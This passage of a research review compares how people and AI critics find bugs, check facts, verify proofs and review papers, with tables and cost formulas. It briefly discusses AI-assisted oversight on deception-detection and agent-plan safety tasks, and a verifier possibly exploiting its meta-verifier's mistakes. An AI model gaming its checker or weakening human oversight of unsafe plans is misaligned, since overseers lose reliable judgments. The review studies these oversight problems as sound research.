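The study is small, and its result on injected issues is too uncertain to rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm. The published regression estimate converts to almost identical odds of finding an issue with and without ChatGPT's review, but the 95% interval runs from about half the odds to about double. For a reviewer who finds 50% of issues alone, that interval corresponds to finding between 33% and 67% with ChatGPT's review.

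### Longer reviews, minor issues and no time saved

Reviews that started from ChatGPT's comments contained more issues, but ChatGPT's additional issues were rated less severe on average than the others. Two outside developers rated the issues from 1 (the author need not fix it before approval) to 3 (a showstopper). The injected issues averaged 2.2, additional issues that people found without help averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's additional issues averaged 1.6. The two raters agreed only loosely, but they rarely gave the same issue opposite scores.

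One of ChatGPT's low-rated comments praised a method's logic and suggested adding code comments to explain it, although the code was already fairly clear. ChatGPT also missed a serious bug in the number converter, which used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

Starting from a review did not save time. Developers took an average of 42 minutes without help, 56 with ChatGPT's review and 57 with the complete review, although the differences were not statistically significant. Even a complete review takes time to read and check against the code. Developers felt about equally confident in all three conditions.

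Comments from newer AI reviewers can still take a lot of effort to read. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 53% of developers reported AI comments that were too long or complex, and 39% reported too many AI comments. Meta had a related problem when it showed reviewers AI-written fixes based on their own comments. According to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers felt responsible for checking these fixes too. Total review time rose by 3%, though the increase was not statistically significant, and the team decided to hide the fixes until a reviewer chose to open them.

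Tufano and colleagues recommend showing developers an AI review only after they have finished their own, as do Crupi and colleagues. This should keep the AI review from influencing the developer's own search, but it would take longer, and neither group tested it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for controlled experiments on how to present AI help to reviewers, including whether they check the AI's output before acting on it.

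Seeing earlier comments can also help reviewers find bugs they would otherwise overlook. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment with 85 participants in which existing review comments had this effect for particular types of bug. For example, a comment about one unchecked input might prompt a reviewer to look for others.

### Inspecting separately and merging the lists

People and AI found very different problems when they inspected the same interface separately. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (Campos, Marques and Nakamura, 2025) compared them on 16 screenshots of a prototype for assessing children in intensive care. Four experienced inspectors looked for usability problems, such as unclear labels, without seeing any AI output. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o each inspected the same screenshots. The researchers then removed duplicates and decided which reports described real defects.

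| | Defects found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four inspectors | 72 | 92% | 57% |
| Gemini | 55 | 83% | 43% |
| Inspectors and Gemini, merged | 107 | 88% | 84% |

Only 20 defects appeared on both lists, so adding Gemini's list to the inspectors' list contributed 35 more defects, an increase of about half. Precision fell only slightly because most of Gemini's reports were correct. Its false reports included claims that the prototype failed to check what users typed, which nobody could tell from a screenshot.

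The recall figures are too high because Campos and colleagues counted only the 127 defects that an inspector or one of the two models found. The inspectors found 72 defects and Gemini found 55, with 20 in common. Estimating the total from this overlap gives 72 × 55 / 20 = 198 defects, of which the inspectors found 36%, Gemini 28% and the two combined 54%. This estimate is probably too high if people and AI tend to find different kinds of defect. But Gemini found 35 defects that the inspectors missed, and that count does not depend on how many remain undiscovered.

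The comparison also favors people because it pools the work of four inspectors, who spent almost six hours in total. The best single inspector found 34 defects, fewer than Gemini, so a team with only one reviewer should expect a lower combined recall.

The Campos and Tufano studies differ in the task, the AI model and the number of people, so timing may not explain their different results. Neither study had people do the same task in both orders. Still, Campos and colleagues show that a person's findings and an AI's can complement each other when merged, which could not be seen in an experiment with only pre-filled reviews.

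### Independent judgments compared with advice

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared two arrangements more directly in *Beyond AI advice*, using ten datasets of judgments with two possible answers. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and deciding whether news headlines were true. In the usual arrangement, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. In the alternative, a person and the AI judged each case separately. Their answer stood if they agreed; otherwise, a second person decided without seeing the AI's advice.

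The researchers simulated the alternative by combining judgments that people had already made without help. It was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points overall. But it needed a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so some of the gain came from extra human work.

People who received advice mostly trusted the AI too little. When the AI correctly disagreed with them, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who received advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

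Using separate judgments was 10.4 points more accurate than giving advice on cases the AI got right, and 11.9 points less accurate on cases it got wrong. At those rates, separate judgments are more accurate overall if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. In these datasets, it was right 77% of the time.

That loss matters to anyone who wants people to catch an AI's mistakes. It happens because each case gets one answer, so the AI and a mistaken second person can outvote someone who was right. But when bug reports are merged into a list, a bug that only the human reviewer reported stays on the list unless someone deletes it.

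### A checklist with evidence for each answer

AI help given at the start does not always narrow what people find. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested such help on debt-collection cases from a Los Angeles court. A default judgment is a ruling for the party that sued when the defendant does not respond. Before granting one, the court must check that the filings meet several legal requirements, such as proof of the date of the last payment.

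The researchers recruited 66 law students and trained them to check seven requirements in each case. In half the reviews, students had only the case files, while in the other half they also saw an AI's answer for each requirement, with a short explanation and quotes linked to the original pages. The table covers the five requirements for which some cases had defects. Here, a claim is a student's decision that the case fails a requirement.

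| Requirement | Defects | Precision, without AI → with AI | Recall, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 32 | 41% → 57% | 91% → 97% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 34% → 57% | 68% → 63% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 46% → 49% | 61% → 94% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 30% → 57% | 79% → 86% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 12% → 21% | 50% → 50% |

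Precision rose for all five requirements, and recall fell for only one, by a single defect. Across all five, students caught about 67 of the 89 defects without the AI and 75 with it. Six of the eight extra detections came from one requirement, so the evidence for higher recall is weak. Worledge and colleagues conclude only that precision generally rose without evidence of lower recall. Students with the AI also spent 26% less time on each requirement.

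The checklist may explain why the AI did not narrow the students' search. A developer who starts from a list of comments can stop after checking them, but the students had to answer every question, including those where the AI reported no defect. They were also looking for specific facts in about 55 pages of filings, and linked quotes let them verify those facts quickly.

Two details of the experiment may have affected the result. If students ran out of time, the website automatically marked the remaining requirements as satisfied. Slower students without the AI could therefore have missed defects because they didn't finish. Students also had ten minutes per case, while court staff have about four.

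Students sometimes followed the AI when it was wrong, but they caught most of its mistakes. They were slightly more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, though these differences could be due to chance. Worledge and colleagues do not report the AI's own precision and recall, so it is unclear whether the students caught more defects than the AI did.

### Evidence without the AI's verdict

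In a fact-checking experiment, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI's output to show people. Using people's answers for just the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident had already raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. They then tried to improve those answers by giving people help from the same AI, even though it was right on only 60.5% of those sentences.

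The AI breaks a sentence into factual claims, searches the web and selects quotes from the results. It then explains whether the quotes support each claim and gives a verdict on the whole sentence. Its confidence comes from repeating this process 50 times and measuring how often the valid attempts reach the same verdict.

Of the ten separate groups of raters, one had no help and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table compares three of the groups on the 280 sentences. It shows the accuracy of individual raters, which is lower than that of a majority vote.

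| What raters saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.

Showing raters everything helped most when the AI was right, but did the most harm when it was wrong. Over-reliance then led raters to misjudge about one sentence in six that they would have judged correctly without help. Showing only quotes helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

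A rater who sees only quotes still has to decide what they mean. The quotes may also be accurate and relevant even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. When the AI is wrong, a rater who also sees its reasoning and verdict gets an argument for the wrong answer.

When the AI was wrong, showing raters only its verdict lowered their accuracy, but not by a statistically significant amount. The drop was significant when raters also saw the AI's confidence or its reasoning. Jain and colleagues tried warning raters that the AI could be misleading and, in another test, offering a bonus for accuracy, but neither prevented over-reliance.

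Another group saw two arguments, one for each verdict. They did not over-rely on the AI, but were no more accurate than raters without help. They had a lot of text to read and may have ignored much of it.

The best form depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table stayed the same, showing the verdict and reasoning would work better than showing only the quotes once the AI was right on more than about 74% of the sentences. But for sentences where the AI is that reliable, using its answer directly may be better than asking a person. Confidence-based routing leaves people with the cases where a verdict is most likely to mislead them.

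The advantage of quotes over no help had a p-value of 0.023, but that overstates the evidence because Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with the unaided group. The simplest correction, multiplying the p-value by nine, raises it to about 0.21.

Explanations do not always increase over-reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations and evidence in another fact-checking task. According to the summary in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were no more likely to over-rely on the AI with an explanation than without one, and they often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. However, people in this study were checking answers that the AI had already given, whereas Jain and colleagues compared their raters with people who had no AI help, so their comparison also captures any harm from seeing the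 answer itself.

### What happened as raters gained experience

In a larger test of the quotes by Jain and colleagues, the raters' majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, up from 71.3% in the original unaided vote. Combining these answers with the AI's answers on the remaining sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%.

This test was open to people who had taken part in earlier rounds, so some of the improvement probably came from practice. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. The corresponding overall accuracy was 90.3% when people answered only the 280 hard sentences.

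Giving these more experienced raters the quotes raised overall accuracy only to 90.5% and no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences. Half of the original improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% could therefore be due to practice, though the rounds also differed in how many people rated each sentence.

Showing raters everything, including the AI's confidence, had become harmful, lowering individual accuracy on the 280 hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. As raters improve, the AI's correct verdicts help them less, and its wrong verdicts can mislead them on more sentences they would have judged correctly. A form of help that works for new raters may need retesting a few months later.

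All these figures measure accuracy, not recall. Raters judged one sentence at a time, so they never had to search a long answer for errors. Accuracy also treats accepting a false statement and rejecting a true one as equal mistakes, so it can rise when raters reject fewer true statements, even if they catch no more false ones.

### Tests on AI safety tasks

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up also led by Jain, covers 3,957 items from eight datasets, with tasks such as detecting deception by an AI and judging whether an AI agent's plan is safe. Panels of three unaided people were right on 62.5% of the items, and the AI model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The panels were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so someone who always knew which to believe would be right on 78.0%.

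Routing captured almost none of this potential. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with AI. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than that of the better of the two, the people or the AI. The earlier gain in fact-checking depended on an AI whose confidence reliably indicated its accuracy, and on a group of sentences where people clearly outperformed it.

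AI help also made people worse at correcting the AI. In one form of help, Sonnet gave three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale. On items Sonnet got wrong on its own, the panels' accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it. In another form, Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. On the items Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

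These percentages correspond to c in the editing formula, the chance that a person supplies what the AI missed. It was about 40% lower with either form of help. Overall accuracy hardly changed because people did better on items the AI got right, so reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden the loss. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between groups don't prove that the help caused the difference.

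Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. In two of the datasets, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time, even though they could not see which answer Sonnet preferred.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) suggests that a hint helps when it makes the correct answer easier to verify, for instance by pointing to one passage in a long text. A hint fails if it takes too much effort to check or distracts people from careful reasoning. A code critic's comment that names a line and an input that makes it fail should be more useful than a general warning about error handling.

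People's judgments of AI agents' plans come closest to measuring recall. When the plans were detailed, people without help recognized 89.7% of the unsafe ones, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for people with the two forms of AI help. People with help were better at recognizing safe plans, so they raised fewer false alarms, but they missed more unsafe plans.

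## What people add as AI critics and AI checkers improve

In the CriticGPT experiment, people improved the critic's reviews mainly by deleting false claims. AI models can now delete some false claims too, at least in mathematics. Stronger critics also leave fewer bugs for people to find, although people still raise points that AI reviewers rarely raise.

### A second model that checks the critic

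The Chinese company DeepSeek built an AI checker for critiques of mathematical proofs, described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The team started with a critic, which they call a verifier. It reads a problem and a proof, lists the flaws it finds and scores the proof. A rigorous proof gets 1, one with minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0.

Mathematicians had already scored a set of proofs on the same scale. If their score for a proof is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward in training was

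1 − |s′ − s|,

as long as its answer followed the required format.

This reward does not depend on the listed flaws. Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because its third step divides by zero. A verifier that gives it 0 because of an invented error in the first step still gets the full reward.

Shao and colleagues therefore added a further check, which they call meta-verification:

1. Mathematicians scored the verifier's critiques 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the listed flaws existed and justified the verdict.
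2. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores.
3. They trained the verifier again, this time multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's score.

If the meta-verifier gives the critique with the invented error a 0, the verifier's reward falls from 1 to 0.

On proofs set aside for validation, the average quality score of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's verdicts stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned these scores, and training had rewarded the verifier for scoring well with this same model, so some of the gain may come from critiques that exploit the meta-verifier's mistakes. New scores from mathematicians would have been better evidence.

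The check improves precision more directly than recall. A critique that identifies one fatal flaw but misses two others can still get full marks, because that flaw is real and justifies the verdict.

Shao and colleagues used repetition to catch more flaws when labeling new proofs. Their system writes several critiques of each proof and runs several meta-verifications of each critique that reports a flaw. A critique counts as valid if most of its meta-verifications confirm it. The proof gets the lowest score that any critique gave it, if enough valid critiques gave that score. If no reported flaw is confirmed, the proof gets a score of 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to mathematicians.

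If the verifier has a 20% chance of spotting a flaw in any one critique, eight independent critiques have an 83% chance of catching it at least once. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. They explain that checking listed flaws is easier than finding them, which is also the original argument for giving critics to human raters.

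Mathematicians graded the finished system's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that the system's verdicts are useful, but weaker evidence about whether each flaw it lists is real.

### When the critic and its checker share a blind spot

Running a critic many times helps only with flaws it sometimes detects. If it never detects a certain kind of error, even 64 critiques will miss it. A checker that makes the same mistake as the critic will also confirm the critic's false claims. This is a concern for DeepSeek's system, where one model ended up doing both jobs.

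In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem with answers instead of critiques. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much a checker would help if it went through a model's answers until it accepted one. For example, if 60% of a model's answers are correct, but 75% of the ones the checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points.

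Strong reasoning models gained very little from checking their own answers. They gained somewhat more from a checker in the same model family, and most from one in a different family. The more two models' answers resembled each other, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Strong models may also have less to gain from a separate check because they often check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% of answers from two older families.

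Checking worked better for mathematics and logic puzzles than for factual questions. A completed Sudoku takes much less work to check than to solve, but checking a statement about chemistry takes roughly the same knowledge as making it. Proofs are therefore a favorable test for an AI checker, and DeepSeek's result may not carry over to factual claims, such as those about an obscure software library.

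Choosing a checker from another company doesn't always help. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, had AI agents review changes to instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. (They are a different team from the Yang and colleagues who built the benchmark of review agents.) One file listed Java 21 as the current version with long-term support, and a human reviewer confirmed this. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both objected that Java 25 was the latest.

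Yang, He and Zhou call this version invented, but Java 25 became a long-term-support release in September 2025, so the two models may have judged an older file by newer facts. Either way, each model would probably have approved the other's comment.

The material under review can also mislead every model at once. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the author's description both gave the intended behavior of a condition, but the code did something else. All the models Yang and colleagues compared on this change accepted the faulty condition.

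At OpenAI, the same model both writes and reviews code. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it could start to write code with problems that it misses as a reviewer, and say they try to test for this.

Several AI models together can find more errors than one model alone. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, inserted errors into scientific papers from eight fields. The best AI reviewer caught 71.6% of them, and six models together caught 83.3%, counting an error as caught if any of the six found it. The 83.3% figure does not account for the false claims that the six lists would contain. Users of a public version of one of these systems complained mostly about false claims and nitpicks.

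Much of the gain can disappear when a model merges the lists into one short review. Yang and colleagues had an AI agent combine three reviews of each code change. Compared with a single review, the share of bugs named in the top five comments rose by 3.5 percentage points when the same model wrote all three reviews and by 2.5 points when three different models wrote them. Both cost more than three times as much as one review.

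### Can people still judge the claims?

People can correct a checker's mistakes only if they can tell which of its claims are true. Maja Trębacz, who presented OpenAI's code reviewer, said that several times she first thought its comment on her own code was wrong, and realized it was right only after an hour of close study. By comparison, contractors in the CriticGPT study typically took around fifty minutes to write a critique of a whole program.

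A person with only ten minutes would have deleted those comments, and the team would have missed real bugs. Under the break-even formula for editing, such mistakes matter more as the critic improves. Trębacz's account may also understate how often they happen, because she wouldn't know about correct comments she dismissed and never reconsidered.

She also said that very experienced engineers OpenAI had hired to evaluate the reviewer found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when they did not maintain the code themselves. This casts some doubt on outside engineers' ratings of AI reviewers, including those OpenAI used to measure its reviewer's accuracy.

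Scientists have similar trouble with criticisms of research papers. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Human reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and AI models wrote the rest. Each scientist rated criticisms of papers in their own subfield.

Two scientists separately rated 908 of the criticisms. They agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but mostly because both said it was. The published figures imply that 165 of the criticisms were rejected by at least one scientist, and only about 36 by both. Some of these disagreements may be about wording, because the scientists could also reject a criticism for being unclear.

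Kim and colleagues also had AI models rate the same criticisms. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists about correctness 88% of the time, slightly more often than the scientists agreed with one another. That agreement rate doesn't show whether the model can pick out false criticisms. The scientists called about 89% of the criticisms correct, so a checker that approved everything would have agreed with them about as often.

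A developer's decision to ignore a comment is even weaker evidence that it is false. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* examined 383 AI agent suggestions that projects had not adopted. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect or would have broken the code. In 24.0% of cases, the developers fixed the problem another way, and in 16.4% the change was unnecessary or someone had already dealt with the issue. The low adoption rate for AI suggestions is therefore a poor measure of their precision.

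### What people add to a stronger code reviewer

The October 2026 benchmark by Yang and colleagues gives some idea of how people's contribution changes as AI reviewers improve. Human reviewers caught half of its 1,000 open-source bugs before the change was merged, and people found the rest later. The combined figures below show how many bugs a team would catch if it kept every bug that either the human reviewers or the AI found. Yang and colleagues report the figure for Claude Opus 5, and the others come from applying the same calculation to their published detection rates.

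| AI reviewer | Found by the AI | Added by human reviewers | Combined | Share of the AI's misses that people caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.7% | 20.5 points | 68.2% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.0 points | 73.3% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.9% | 10.2 points | 82.1% | 36% |

People's contribution fell by half in the five months between the first model and the last. They caught a similar share of the bugs each model missed, but the newer models missed fewer.

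These figures come from a calculation, not an experiment with teams. Human reviewers catch exactly half the bugs because of how the researchers built the benchmark. In a project where people catch most bugs during review, they would add more. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has found, and the calculation assumes that people would search just as well after reading the AI's comments.

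Yang and colleagues also estimated that, with other conditions held constant, AI reviewers were more likely to miss bugs in large changes, in changes that mixed different kinds of files (such as code, tests and settings), and in changes meant to fix another bug. For example, if a reviewer catches 60% of the bugs in changes that add a feature, the researchers estimate that it would catch about 44% in otherwise similar bug fixes. They suggest that reviewers concentrate on whether the fix works and overlook new problems it causes.

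Bugs visible in the changed lines were much easier to catch. A reviewer with a 50% chance of catching a bug that requires information from elsewhere would have a 72% chance of catching a visible one. AI reviewers also did worse on usability problems and less severe bugs. The programming language and the size of the project made no clear difference.

Detection was as much as 25.5 percentage points lower on a company's private code than on open-source code. Only 23% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% of the open-source bugs, and this difference explained about a fifth of the gap. The rest may be partly due to specialized knowledge missing from the models' training data.

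The AI reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. Running code can help reviewers diagnose bugs and avoid false alarms, but only 8% of their steps did so. In one case, Claude Opus 5 built part of a project to prove that the released version would lack a necessary file.

People were better than the AI reviewers at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. A team that assigns the most serious bugs to people and the minor ones to AI may therefore do better with the reverse.

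### What people add to reviews of scientific papers

The ratings that Kim and colleagues collected also show that AI reviewers do not mostly find trivial problems. The table compares three AI reviewers with the human reviewers whom the scientists rated best and worst on each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms rated correct | Criticisms rated correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated person | 92% | 48% |
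| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Lowest-rated person | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers made more false claims than the best person, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best person is too large to attribute to chance. The format may have helped the AI reviewers, who could make at most five criticisms and had to support each one with quotations, whereas people had no limit and averaged about nine.

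No human reviewer had raised about 26% of the AI criticisms, and the scientists rated 82% of these correct. A single AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points made by any one person, compared with 26% for a second person. Three AI reviewers together raised 46%.

The AI reviewers repeated one another much more than people did. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two AI reviewers, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% of pairs from two people. Replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI would therefore reduce variety only slightly, but replacing all three would lose more than half of the specific points that people raise. The researchers used an AI model to identify matching criticisms and adjusted the results for its error rate.

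The scientists praised the AI reviewers for reading the code submitted with a paper, which one scientist said would take too much time to do regularly. In that case, GPT-5.2 noticed that the paper's main formula didn't clearly match its published algorithm.

### Checkable errors and judgments of purpose

Refuting two of the AI criticisms that scientists rejected took very different knowledge. One, from Claude Opus 4.5, was that a paper on air pollution had not corrected for a known bias in climate models. The paper describes the correction over several lines, so anyone who reads them can see that the claim is false.

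GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not including enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The criticism was accurate, but the scientist who rated it explained that CERN keeps this information internally and does not normally expect authors to publish it. A reviewer has to know the field's publishing norms to reject this criticism.

An error is checkable if a written requirement, a test, a calculation or another agreed source can settle whether it exists. Other review comments are about whether a change is useful, what it leaves out, or what its author intended. These can also be right or wrong, but judging them may require knowledge that nobody has written down.

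Instruction files for coding agents involve many such judgments. A rule in one can change how an agent behaves throughout a project, yet no ordinary test shows whether the rule is necessary. In November 2026, Yang, He and Zhou reported on 446 pull requests in which both people and AI had reviewed such files. AI had written or helped write the file in 139 of them, and in 109 of those (78%) a person raised a substantive concern that the AI reviewer had missed. The researchers did not report how often the AI reviewer raised one that people had missed.

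People focused far more than AI reviewers on what a file left out. Missing rules, commands or examples accounted for 24.6% of people's comments and 5.4% of AI reviewers' comments. Formatting and structure accounted for 2.8% of people's comments and 19.0% of AI reviewers' comments. One person questioned whether a project wanted AI agents to use a certain feature at all, and another pointed out that an instruction was meant for the maintainer, not the agent.

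These comments include only what AI reviewers mentioned, so they don't show what the reviewers could find if asked. To test that, Yang, He and Zhou ran three AI reviewers on the same kind of file, with access to the full project, and counted how many of 1,912 concerns raised by people each one reproduced.

| Kind of concern | Human concerns | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
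| False, outdated or inconsistent statements, and commands or links that don't work | 513 | 5.3% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| Missing content | 648 | 4.2% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| Whether the content is useful, justified and in the right place | 370 | 2.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| All concerns | 1,912 | 3.9% | 3.2% | 1.3% |

The first three rows combine the study's narrower categories and leave some out. A few concerns also fall into two categories.

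Together, the three reviewers reproduced 132 concerns, or 6.9%. They did better on checkable errors than on questions of purpose, but poorly on both, so the lack of a clear standard can't fully explain the low rate. Codex dismissed many of the changes briefly, and 32% of its reviews were under 600 characters. A prompt written for instruction files might do better.

The study also lacks a human comparison for the 6.9%. Among the scientists, one person raised only 26% of another's points, so a second human reviewer of an instruction file might also miss most of the first one's concerns. The AI reviewers got no credit for valid concerns that people had not raised, and each reviewed a file only once. The result is strong evidence that people and AI raise different concerns about these files, but it doesn't show that AI reviews of them are worthless.

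Comments by people and AI agents on ordinary code differ in a similar way. In the 278,790 conversations that *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* covers, more than 95% of the AI agents' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects. People reviewing other people's code used 31% of their comments to try to understand it instead, for example by asking why a change removed part of a test setup. The share was 17% when they reviewed code written by AI agents.

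The answer to a question like this may reveal a bug, although the question itself does not count as a detected bug. The answer can also give the reviewer information needed to judge other comments. People sometimes shared such knowledge directly, for instance by pointing out a project's conventions, and projects adopted 75.8% of the code suggestions in these comments.

AI reviewers can check some of these matters once somebody writes the answer down. In one change that Yang, He and Zhou examined, the author had decided to support Python 3.12 and leave out graphics processors for now. Codex recommended keeping support for Python 3.10 and adding the graphics option. If the project's review instructions stated the author's decision, an AI reviewer could check the file against it. A person would still have to decide which versions to support and when to change that.

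## Choosing between missed bugs and false claims in training and in deployed review

How readily a reviewer should raise doubtful complaints depends on what its mistakes cost. Trębacz and colleagues set a rule for OpenAI's code reviewer that puts a value on each possible comment:

p × S − K − (1 − p) × F.

Here p is the chance that the comment is right, S is the loss avoided by catching the bug, K is the loss from time spent checking the comment, and F is the additional loss from a false alarm.

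### When a comment is worth making

A comment is worth making if this value is above zero, which means that

p > (K + F) / (S + F).

Suppose checking a comment costs $10 and a false alarm does another $5 in damage. If missing the bug would cost $100, the reviewer should mention it at any confidence above 15/105, or about 14%. If missing it would cost only $20, the threshold rises to 15/25, or 60%.

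The critic in an earlier example had five possible complaints, whose chances of being true ranged from 90% down to 10%. Under these assumptions, it should list the four most likely to be true if they concern serious bugs, but only the top two if they concern minor ones.

The rule also explains why nitpicks can do net harm. If fixing a problem saves less than the 10 spent checking the comment, the break-even confidence is above 100%, so the comment isn't worth making even if it is certainly true. Making a comment easier to check lowers the break-even. If a comment includes an input that crashes the program, and this cuts the amount spent on checking from 10 to 2, the break-even for the minor bug falls from 60% to 28%.

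The harm done by missed bugs and false claims varies between projects, and a payment system should get more warnings than a research notebook. Trębacz and colleagues therefore think teams should be able to adjust the trade-off through written instructions for a task or a repository.

The formula treats each comment separately, but a false alarm can make developers ignore later comments. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI security auditors, notes that human factors research calls this "disuse" and often traces it to false alarms. If a reviewer finds 80% of bugs but developers read only half of its comments, they learn of 40% of the bugs. If another reviewer finds 60% and developers read 90% of its comments, they learn of 54%. OpenAI accepts somewhat lower recall in its deployed reviewer for roughly this reason. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code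 Review Practices*, 11% of developers reported scaling back AI review after negative feedback.

### When filtering stops paying

A team can use the same values to decide whether a person should filter a critic's claims before a developer sees them. If finding a bug is worth 100, a true claim that reaches the developer is worth 90, after subtracting 10 for the effort of checking it, and a false claim is worth -15.

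In the earlier example, the editor deleted 4 of the critic's 80 true claims and 30 of its 60 false ones. Those deletions lose 4 × 90 = 360 and save 30 × 15 = 450, so filtering is a net gain. If each bug were worth 200, the 4 mistaken deletions would lose 4 × 190 = 760, more than the 450 saved by the 30 correct ones.

To find the break-even point, let q be the critic's precision, and let a and b again be the chances that the person keeps a true claim and a false one. Per claim, filtering saves (1 − q)(1 − b)(K + F) and loses q(1 − a)(S − K). The two are equal when

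q = (1 − b)(K + F) / [(1 − b)(K + F) + (1 − a)(S − K)].

If the critic is more precise than this, filtering does more harm than good. The table uses the same costs as before and the same editor, who keeps 95% of true claims and 50% of false ones.

| Cost of the bug | Confidence needed to make a comment | Critic precision above which filtering stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 94% |
| 100 | 14% | 62.5% |
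| 200 | 7% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 13% |

An editor could therefore delete doubtful claims about minor problems but leave doubtful claims about severe ones for the developer to check.

The calculation leaves out the editor's time. If the time spent examining each claim is worth 3, the break-even precision for a bug worth 100 drops from 62.5% to 37.5%. If it is worth 10, the same as the developer's time per claim, filtering is never worthwhile, because it saves at most 7.5 per claim. A separate editor makes more sense when several people would otherwise have to check the same claim.

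The calculation also leaves out bugs that the editor found and the critic missed. In the example there were four, which would make up for the four deleted by mistake if they were equally serious.

### Why training can tolerate more false claims

When a critic's output serves as a training signal, a missed bug rewards a bad answer and a false claim penalizes a good one. Trębacz and colleagues write that automated checks in training should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they are over-sensitive. No developer has to read the false alarms, so the checking cost K is close to zero. These checks can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended.

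Research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker scores each answer, offers some support for this choice. In that research, a "false positive" is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, which corresponds to a bug that a critic misses.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed a checker that makes both kinds of mistake at random. In their theory, the direction of learning depends on

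J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected.

If J is above zero, the model improves, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse. In Mahmud's hardware test, GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of buggy modules and rejected 58.8% of correct ones, which gives a J of 0.39. Developers would soon tire of a reviewer that rejected so many correct modules, but according to this theory it could still improve a model in training.

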